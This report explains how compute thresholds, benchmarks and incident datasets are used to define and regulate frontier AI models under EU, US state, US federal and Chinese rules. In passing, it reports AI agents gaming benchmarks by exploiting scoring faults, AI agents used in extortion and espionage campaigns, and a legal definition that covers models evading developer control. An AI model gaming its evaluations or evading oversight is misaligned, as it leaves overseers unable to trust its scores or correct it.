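# Existing benchmarks and incident datasets as measures of frontier AI risk

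## What do metrics and thresholds do in frontier AI rules?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Laws, technical standards and the safety policies of AI companies place extra duties on developers of such models, because the skills that make a model useful to a programmer or a chemist may also help a criminal. Depending on the rule, the developer must notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it against theft or hold back its release. Rule-makers need a measurable way to tell which models these duties apply to.

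A metric is a measured quantity, such as the share of test questions a model answers correctly. A threshold is the value of a metric at which a duty, safeguard or review begins. For example, Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, treats the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model as one approximation of its capabilities. The Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a model carries systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

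A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, uses GSM8K as an example. Its tasks are grade-school maths word problems, its metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one, and the score is taken as a measure of a broader ability, multi-step mathematical reasoning. An incident dataset is a collection of recorded events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. One entry might be a case from early 2025, described in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month.

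Mathematical reasoning is a construct, an abstract property that a test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a language model's capability can't be measured directly the way a person's height can. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators of generative AI therefore face the kind of measurement problem that social scientists work on. Evaluators have to record a proxy, a measurable quantity that they use in place of the one they care about. The GSM8K score is a proxy for mathematical reasoning. Training compute is a looser proxy, since it tends to rise with ability but doesn't test anything the model does.

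### Scoping, triggering and tracking

Rule-makers can use a measure to decide which models a rule covers, to trigger a safeguard or a review, or to track harm over time, and each use has different requirements.

A rough measure is often enough to decide whom a rule covers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes compute as an "initial filter" and compares it with filters in other fields. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Regulators use that number to decide which platforms to examine, and a platform that reaches it is not necessarily harmful. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, and outside parties such as cloud providers can check it without seeing how the model works. Training cost also rises with compute,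 from about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations to $70 million for 10²⁶ at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, so a compute threshold mostly excludes small developers.

A compute threshold that works as an initial filter can fail badly as a trigger for safeguards. Suppose that it picks out 20 models, of which two could seriously help an attacker. If developers must notify the regulator and run tests, the 18 false alarms lead to some paperwork and some weeks of testing, and the tests should find the other two. If developers must withhold the models from the market, the threshold blocks 18 harmless products. Compute also doesn't show which safeguard a model needs, since a model that can write malicious code and one that can explain how to grow a pathogen may have used the same amount. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend attaching light, reversible duties to crude proxies and keeping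 burdensome, definitive ones for measures that track the risk more closely.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a two-stage procedure based on similar reasoning. Every general-purpose model would take an inexpensive capability screen, and only models that score above a minimum or are meant for high-risk uses would then undergo targeted safety tests. Vanschoren warns that this procedure could miss dangerous models that score below the frontier, and proposes adding early checks for manipulation and loss of control to catch some of them.

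Tracking harm requires a different kind of metric. When Heim and Koessler wrote, training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so the number of models above a fixed compute threshold would have risen whether or not anyone was harmed. Incident records measure harm much more directly, and the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. But an unreleased model has no recorded incidents, so these records are a poor guide to whether it should be released.

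### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts thresholds by the metric they use. A compute threshold limits the number of operations used in training. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version that Jackson and colleagues tabulate, rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if, among other conditions, it automates whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be. In the template Koessler and colleagues give, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Aviation has long used limits of this kind. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing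 should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

In this scheme, compute is furthest from harm, capability is closer, and risk is closest. Capability and risk are easy to confuse, partly because companies have used the words loosely; OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds". Risk also depends on conditions outside the model, such as who can use it. If two companies have equally capable models, but one is open to anybody and the other is restricted to vetted customers, both models fall on the same side of a capability threshold, yet the risk from them may differ a great deal. Some company thresholds take partial account of risk. The AI developer Magic's threshold, for example, applies when a model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new software vulnerabilities at least tenfold. This describes what an attacker could gain, but not how likely anyone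 is to try.

Koessler and colleagues see real advantages in rules that limit risk directly. Expected deaths or dollars lost give a common unit for comparing cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may let a company accept far more danger in one field than in another without noticing. But they object that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. Past incidents are few, so estimates rely on models and expert judgement, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know their systems, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's vulnerabilities. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making release decisions.

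In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that capability thresholds are still the usual way of deciding what risk to accept, and that they mostly capture the possibility of harm while often neglecting outside factors such as the threat landscape. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), it does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition. Without that link, an outsider cannot tell how much risk a given threshold allows.

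### From training compute to damage

For example, a developer spends compute on training a model, and the model reaches some score on a hacking benchmark. A criminal then gets further with the model's help than without it and breaks into a company's network, and the company suffers damage. A rule that measures an early step in this sequence relies on every later step following from it.

More training compute usually brings a higher score, but the compute needed for a given score keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates, from two families of Meta's LLaMA models, that compute efficiency improves four- to eightfold each year, with wide margins of error. At a fivefold annual gain, a score that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 4 × 10²³ two years later, well under the European threshold. Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, and Heim and Koessler cite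 estimates that such improvements can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the original compute. In a technique called distillation, a small model learns from a larger one's outputs and can gain abilities that its own training run would not have produced. Finally, a model may do better when it uses more compute for each answer, and *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) criticizes thresholds on training compute for not counting this.

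A benchmark score can overstate or understate an AI system's ability to help an attacker. Meta's safety framework ties the automated break-in of a well-protected corporate network to success in "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player hunts for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. An AI agent may score well on such exercises by finding the answers or exploiting a fault in the scoring program, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) documents for agent benchmarks. It may also score badly because the test set-up lacked a tool it needed. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) attributes overestimates to benchmarking itself, because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. Even an accurate score does not measure uplift, the increase in a person's success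 that is due to the AI system. Amazon's framework counts only help beyond what other public tools and research provide, which a score for the model alone cannot show.

According to Heim and Koessler, whether AI capabilities lead to attacks depends on the number, capacity and willingness of malicious actors, and on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Jackson and colleagues describe an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. The AI company Anthropic attributed the campaign in November 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Such cases show that AI-assisted attacks happen, but not at what rate, because failed and undetected attempts are not counted.

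Damage also varies for reasons unrelated to the model. An intrusion that disrupts a firm with good backups for only an afternoon may stop a hospital from treating patients. In the extortion campaign of early 2025, ransom demands reached $500,000, but a victim's actual losses may be lower or much higher.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk because it is connected to risk only through several imperfect correlations. To illustrate, suppose each of the four links between compute and damage had a correlation of 0.8, an invented and generous figure, and each quantity depended linearly on only the one before it. The correlation between compute and damage would then be 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and compute would account for roughly 17% of the variation in damage.

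### Four questions for any proxy

Coverage, which psychologists call content validity, is how fully a measure includes the important parts of a risk. A hacking benchmark made up only of capture-the-flag exercises leaves out phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Benchmarks across a whole field can also share a gap. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks their designers specified in advance.

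Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Evaluators can check part of this by comparing how different tests rank the same models. Two hacking benchmarks should produce similar rankings (convergent validity), and those rankings should differ somewhat from the ranking on a test of, say, general knowledge (discriminant validity). If all three rankings agree, the hacking benchmarks may be measuring little more than general ability.

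Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts an outcome outside the test. A benchmark can have construct validity without it. For example, a benchmark might accurately measure a model's ability to write malicious code but predict future attacks poorly, if the obstacle for criminals was collecting the money safely. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about safety scores, noting that halving a model's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that benchmarks often fail to predict performance in the real world. Predictive validity matters legally because the EU AI Act's preamble calls for thresholds and benchmarks that are "strong predictors" of capabilities and systemic risk.

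A proxy that meets all these criteria may still fail once a rule depends on it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to lose its value when people begin to aim at it. Developers want high scores on a public leaderboard, but some may want low ones under a rule that attaches duties to high scores. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might adjust its result on a particular benchmark without changing the model's capabilities much. Compute is harder to game, because using less of it with a given training method generally produces a weaker model. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that firms gain more from influencing a benchmark's design when more depends on its scores. Risk estimates face the same pressure, since a company that must stay under a limit has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and splitting the work, so that one person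 estimates, for example, the chance that an attacker acquires a pathogen and another estimates the chance of its release.

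## Which existing measures are in use?

Binding laws on frontier models rely mostly on training compute. The EU AI Act and the laws of three American states contain a compute threshold, and none sets a benchmark score that triggers a duty. Benchmark results serve as evidence under these laws, often through safety policies that the companies write themselves. A presidential order of June 2026 and a Chinese national standard give test results a larger role, but neither formally binds developers.

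### Capability and compute in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Under Article 51, evaluators establish this with suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks". The article's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. Because the article names no benchmark and sets no score, a developer whose model falls below that threshold cannot tell from the text whether the model's capabilities give it systemic-risk status.

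The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), which form Annex XIII of the Act, list seven criteria. The first three are the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, and its training compute, for which estimates of cost, time or energy may be substituted. Another is the kind of material the model takes in and produces, such as biological sequences. Benchmarks and other capability evaluations form a single criterion, which covers the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The remaining two are the model's business users and its end-users.

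The annex gives these criteria no weights, and its only number is 10,000 registered business users in the Union, at which a model is presumed to have a high impact on the internal market. None of the criteria measures harm, but they let the Commission act on a test result where a compute threshold would miss a model. For example, a company might use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on a larger one's outputs, and the small model might match the best systems at finding software vulnerabilities. The compute-based presumption would not apply, and the model might have few users, so capability evaluations would be the main ground for designating it.

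Article 51 also requires the Commission to change the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation, without amending the Act itself. According to one of the Act's recitals, the compute threshold should be adjusted and supplemented with benchmarks. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has worked on a way to score capabilities for this purpose, but it remains a proposal.

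Crossing the threshold has had greater consequences since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require providers to reduce risks. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Risk tiers in the Code of Practice

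Once a model is classified as carrying systemic risk, its provider must assess and reduce that risk, and tests matter more than compute for this purpose. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes model evaluations as integral throughout a model's life. Companies that sign the Code commit to a safety and security framework meant to keep systemic risks at an acceptable level.

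The framework sorts risk into tiers. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, these tiers must be measurable, based on model capabilities, and set before the provider assesses the model. The provider compares its risk estimates with the tiers and is supposed to release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable. Setting the tiers in advance stops a company from relaxing its standard just before a launch because a model scored worse than it had hoped.

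However, the Code lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could get the same score on the same hacking benchmark and reach opposite decisions, and both could be following the Code. The Code is also optional, so the tiers are guidance on how to meet a binding duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers may show compliance with the Act by other suitable means.

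### One definition in three American states

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model by compute alone. *California SB 53* (2025) defines it as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that is broadly trained and can be adapted to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. The law also covers developers before they reach the threshold, if they have begun training a model and intend to use that much compute.

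The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template across the three states. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the threshold to Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration's order on AI, which predates the state laws and which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

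Under the Californian law, a developer's duties depend on its revenue as well as on compute. Any frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering, for example, its intended uses, and must report critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with annual gross revenues above $500 million including its affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A start-up with revenues of $400 million would have no duty to publish a framework, even if it trained the most capable model in the world. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

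California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports. New York has delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

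### Harm in numbers

The state laws also put figures on the harm they are meant to prevent. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that New York copied its definition of "catastrophic risk" from California, and Illinois uses the same numbers. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

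- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes much of the harm on record. In the extortion campaign against 17 organisations, a human criminal directed the AI agent, and even if every victim had paid the highest reported demand of $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. The definition also requires a "single incident", so a thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without meeting it, unless a court treated them as one event. New York also specifies that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

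Another exclusion resembles a test of uplift. A risk does not count if it comes from information that anyone can find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's advice on pathogens because a rival's model gives the same advice.

The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how probable, and a risk threshold in Koessler and colleagues' sense needs both. Two assessors might agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to a $1 billion cyberattack and still disagree about whether that risk is "material". The figures are also far below those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so an attack that killed 200 people could count as a catastrophe under California's definition but not as severe harm under OpenAI's.

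### California's annual review

California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Benchmark scores would do poorly on the second factor, because developers can't test a model before training it.

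The department can only advise on the number, and the Legislature would have to change it. In the EU, the Commission can make such a change by delegated act. The Californian statute's annual review of definitions does not cover the harm figures, so the 50 people and the $1 billion will stay the same unless legislators change them separately.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by a group of researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, treats which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the main choices in implementing the law. The report presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. On that view, the compute threshold only has to select the companies that must explain how they judge danger.

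### How a benchmark result enters through a company framework

The states require large developers to define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but do not set the thresholds for them. A company usually states such a threshold in words. OpenAI's "High" level in cybersecurity, for example, covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. No benchmark measures this directly, so the company runs related tests, such as capture-the-flag exercises and simulated networks, and its staff judge whether the combined results meet the description.

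Suppose a model solves 85% of the capture-the-flag tasks but never gets through a simulated corporate network without help. The 85% score would not determine whether the company applies its safeguards, though it would be evidence for either decision. The company could conclude that the model falls short of the threshold, because the simulation is closer to a real attack. It could also decide that the simulation lacked some tool an attacker would have, and apply its safeguards as a precaution.

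By the time it releases a frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do so in a system card, the document that AI companies commonly publish with a new model. The laws do not specify which benchmarks to report, and developers may redact details to protect trade secrets or security.

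A benchmark score could still acquire legal force this way. A large developer must comply with the framework it has published, and New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company wrote that it would restrict access to any model scoring above 60% on a named test, failing to restrict a model that scored 65% would expose it to a penalty. But the company would have chosen the test and the threshold itself, and it could change both if it published the new framework with a justification within 30 days. General thresholds carry less legal risk, so the penalties may discourage companies from setting precise ones.

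Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements and examines the developer's internal controls. The auditor can therefore catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but the law sets no benchmark score for judging whether a company's threshold is too lenient.

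### A classified benchmark at federal level

The US federal government has chosen a measure much closer to capability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The process is to include a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the Director of the National Security Agency determines whether a model has reached it. The order does not use compute or company revenue as criteria.

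The order binds federal agencies, but developers' cooperation is voluntary. Under its framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the designation. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get early access. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or clearance for new models.

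The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order leaves the agencies to define a covered frontier model by 1 August. According to the report, coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies draw the criteria narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The benchmark also focuses on cyber capabilities, so it would not identify a model whose only dangerous capabilities were in biology.

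The criteria remain unpublished. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an opinion piece written as the deadline passed, De Mooy (2026) reports that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. She accepts that some test details should stay classified, but argues that developers should be able to predict whether a review will apply to them. She compares this to export controls, where governments have published bit lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware while keeping their own assessment methods secret. She suggests a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by classified tests.

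The government has intervened in release decisions even though participation is voluntary. De Mooy describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Congressional Research Service also says that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Capability evidently mattered in that case, but no criteria were published, so outsiders cannot tell which result on which test would have changed the decision.

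### Guidance on running tests

Most official work on benchmarks concerns how to run them well. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide that the US standards institute, NIST, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released in January 2026. The voluntary guide covers how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyze and report the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose of evaluation, though they may be especially useful where time, expertise or money is short.

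A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, deals with the uncertainty in a score. NIST illustrates its statistical methods with 22 frontier language models and three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (scientific knowledge), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual general knowledge). A regulator could use the methods to judge whether a model's score is distinguishable from a threshold, but none of the three benchmarks was built to measure whether a model would help an attacker.

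Other NIST projects offer alternatives to public, ready-made tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August 2026 draft of a four-stage method that organisations can use to build evaluations for their own objectives. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports on a separate programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text.

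The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes adversarial testing of safeguards and the evaluation of AI agents that use tools over long tasks, although many of its practices carry over to those agent evaluations. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who follows it may produce a sound score on a hacking benchmark but will find no advice on how high a score is too high.

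CAISI also runs its own evaluations. In May 2026 it published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and estimated that the model's capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI based the estimate on benchmarks in five domains, combined into a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. If one model has a 50% chance on a task, a model 200 points higher has odds of three to one, or 75%. The scale is a careful way to rank models, but a model's score doesn't require anyone to act. CAISI's evaluations may have more practical effect on government purchasing, since NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation for federal procurement. It is unclear how much of CAISI's evaluation work the public will see. De Mooy cites reports that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing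 its model assessments.

### Pass rates and grades

China's national standard for the security of generative AI services sets pass rates on banks of test questions. The European and American laws give no test score this role. The Chinese standard is recommended, not mandatory. Its questions mainly check whether a service produces prohibited content and refuses the right requests, rather than whether it has dangerous capabilities. A model with advanced hacking skills could therefore pass by refusing to display them, and a small chatbot without such skills could fail.

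AILuminate is a benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. It grades chat systems by comparing their responses to hazardous prompts with those of reference systems. A buyer can use the grade to choose between products. But the grade reflects how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, so it provides little information about what a thief could do with a stolen copy after removing them.

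### Where compute decides and where it does not

| Measure | Status | Number or test | What it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Binding | 10²⁵ FLOP; benchmarks without a set score | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Binding on the Commission | Seven criteria, including benchmarks and 10,000 business users | Designation of individual models |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary guidance | Capability tiers that each provider defines | Whether a risk is acceptable |
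| California SB 53 | Binding | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million revenue | Which developers have duties, and how many |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, enforced from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, in effect from January 2027 | Same as California | Same, with audits from 2028 |
| Executive Order 14409 | Binding on agencies, voluntary for developers | Classified cyber benchmark | Which models the government may review early |
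| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft guidance | No threshold | How to run and report benchmarks |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Proposal | 10²⁶ FLOP | Which systems would need audits and security tests |
| Chinese generative AI security standard | Recommended standard | Pass rates on question banks | Whether a service meets the standard |
| MLCommons AILuminate | Voluntary industry benchmark | Grades relative to reference systems | Nothing in law |

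Binding rules usually identify a frontier model by its training compute, and the federal bill in the table, which De Mooy describes, would continue this. Compute is more decisive in the American states than in Europe. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP comes under the European presumption, but the three state laws do not cover it, even if it is very good at writing malicious code. If a model used only 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and matched the best systems on every hacking test, the Commission could still designate it based on those results, but California, New York and Illinois could not. The National Security Agency could treat it as a covered frontier model, though early access would require the developer's agreement.

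## Why do regulators adopt measures that already exist?

Legislators have published little about why they based frontier AI rules on training compute. California's statute comes closest to giving a reason. It lists factors to consider in the annual review of its definitions, such as simplicity and outside verification, and these favour a count of operations. Most other arguments for compute come from researchers, some of whom wrote after the thresholds were in place. Heim and Koessler, for example, published theirs in May 2024, seven months after Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10²⁶ threshold. Their paper can show that the choice was defensible, but it can't show that US officials made it for those reasons.

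### Legal certainty and low cost

Companies want to know whether a law applies to a model before they spend money on it, and regulators want to avoid arguing over every release. Heim and Koessler write that easily measured quantities are generally better for legal certainty, while quantities closer to the risk are better for targeting the right models. A law covering "models that can seriously help a hacker" would target the right models, but a developer and a regulator could dispute for months whether a given model qualified. They should be able to settle a dispute over how many operations were used to train the model more quickly.

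Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard method of measuring training compute. They would count only the main training run, whereas the EU and California also count later training. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) say that the Act's term "cumulative compute" would benefit from clarification. A model whose training compute is close to the threshold could fall on either side of it, depending on what the developer counts.

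Compute is also cheap to calculate, and there are two common ways of doing it. One starts from the hardware. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week, so 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 1,000 such chips running at full speed for a year. The other starts from the model. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (word or word fragment) of training data. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives:

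6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Neither calculation requires running the finished model, whereas testing whether a model helps people make a pathogen requires biologists, volunteers and secure facilities. Heim and Koessler argue that a compute filter saves money for both regulators and developers, because most models fall far below the threshold and need no further attention.

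### Pressures inferred from the circumstances

Regulators may adopt existing measures to compare companies, a plausible but undocumented motive. Each company defines its dangerous capability levels in its own words, so a regulator has no common unit for comparing OpenAI's "High" cybersecurity level with Magic's tenfold cut in the cost of finding vulnerabilities. Compute provides a common unit, and Heim and Koessler note that it has a single dimension and lasts, while benchmarks may quickly become outdated.

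Developers often don't release enough detail for outsiders to calculate a model's training compute, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates it for many leading models from their benchmark scores. When Epoch checked this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. These estimates also can't serve as independent evidence of a model's capability, because they are derived from measures of that capability.

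Regulators also adopt existing measures because they depend on providers to assess themselves. Regulators cannot see a private training run, so the EU relies on providers to notify the Commission, and the measure must be one that providers can work out themselves. Erben and colleagues propose that a provider should notify when it commits resources to the main training run. They discuss checking providers' declarations by comparing the results of the two calculation methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

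Companies also produce much of the other evidence already. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, recommended that the EU accept the system cards companies publish instead of making them write the same information again. He estimated that a company already taking reasonable steps on major risks would need at most one extra program manager, lawyer and engineer to meet most of the draft's systemic-risk provisions. Companies can more easily accept measures that require so few extra staff. He also warned that provisions can be feasible for big companies and still miss the real risks.

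The evidence on deadlines is stronger, at least in Europe. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties began to apply in August 2025. According to the Joint Research Centre, its pool of outside experts worked from September 2024 to June 2025 on ways to classify models. The centre announced the resulting six studies on 14 October 2025, more than two months after the duties took effect. The studies proposed methods but no finished test, while the 10²⁵ threshold had been in the law from the start. Brundage says the people drafting the Code of Practice worked to an "insane schedule", and blames the European Parliament for not starting the process when it passed the Act.

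Regulators with a short deadline do not always adopt an existing measure. Under the US order of June 2026, agencies had at most two months to define a covered frontier model, yet they had to develop a new classified benchmark. The agencies could draw on the National Security Agency's expertise in cyberattacks, which few regulators have.

Much of the expertise on frontier AI is inside the companies that build it. Erben and colleagues say they based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with AI company employees. Among developers of new reasoning models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) describes a severe shortage of technical AI staff in government. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan,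 2026) reports the size of the EU's evaluation unit when the Commission was about to gain its enforcement powers. In October 2026 the Commission was still facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A unit of 36 people would struggle to build and maintain its own tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, so it has a practical reason to use existing ones. This doesn't prove that understaffing determined the choice of measure.

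### Where 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ came from

Hooker found that none of the policies using these thresholds explained why the number should not be higher or lower. The drafters may have had reasons they didn't publish, and the best clue to those reasons is the state of the technology in late 2023, when the White House issued its order and EU negotiators agreed the Act. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the most capable public model. Epoch AI used the hardware and the length of the run to estimate that training it took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and labels the estimate low-precision.

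On that estimate, the European threshold is just under half of GPT-4's compute, and the American threshold is nearly five times GPT-4's compute. The EU therefore covered the leading models already in use, while the United States covered only a future generation. The European Commission said on a question-and-answer page in December 2023 that the European threshold captured GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Hooker noted in mid-2024 that no deployed model met the American threshold, and described both thresholds as precautionary policy based on a belief that more compute would bring unforeseen risks.

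The drafters probably chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ by looking at the frontier and taking the nearest convenient power of ten below or above it. This is an inference, but no published derivation connects either number to an estimated probability of harm. Heim and Koessler say policymakers need to answer several questions, including which risks to counter, which models could pose them, and at what value of a metric the risk begins. The last question remains unanswered for both thresholds.

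California, New York and Illinois wrote the American threshold into law after President Trump had rescinded the order that introduced it. By copying a familiar number, they avoided having to defend a new one and gave companies the same threshold in each state.

### The dispute over the European threshold

By 2026 the European compute threshold was well behind the frontier. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but listed the criteria for systemic risk among the "de-prioritised" items. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected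 tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

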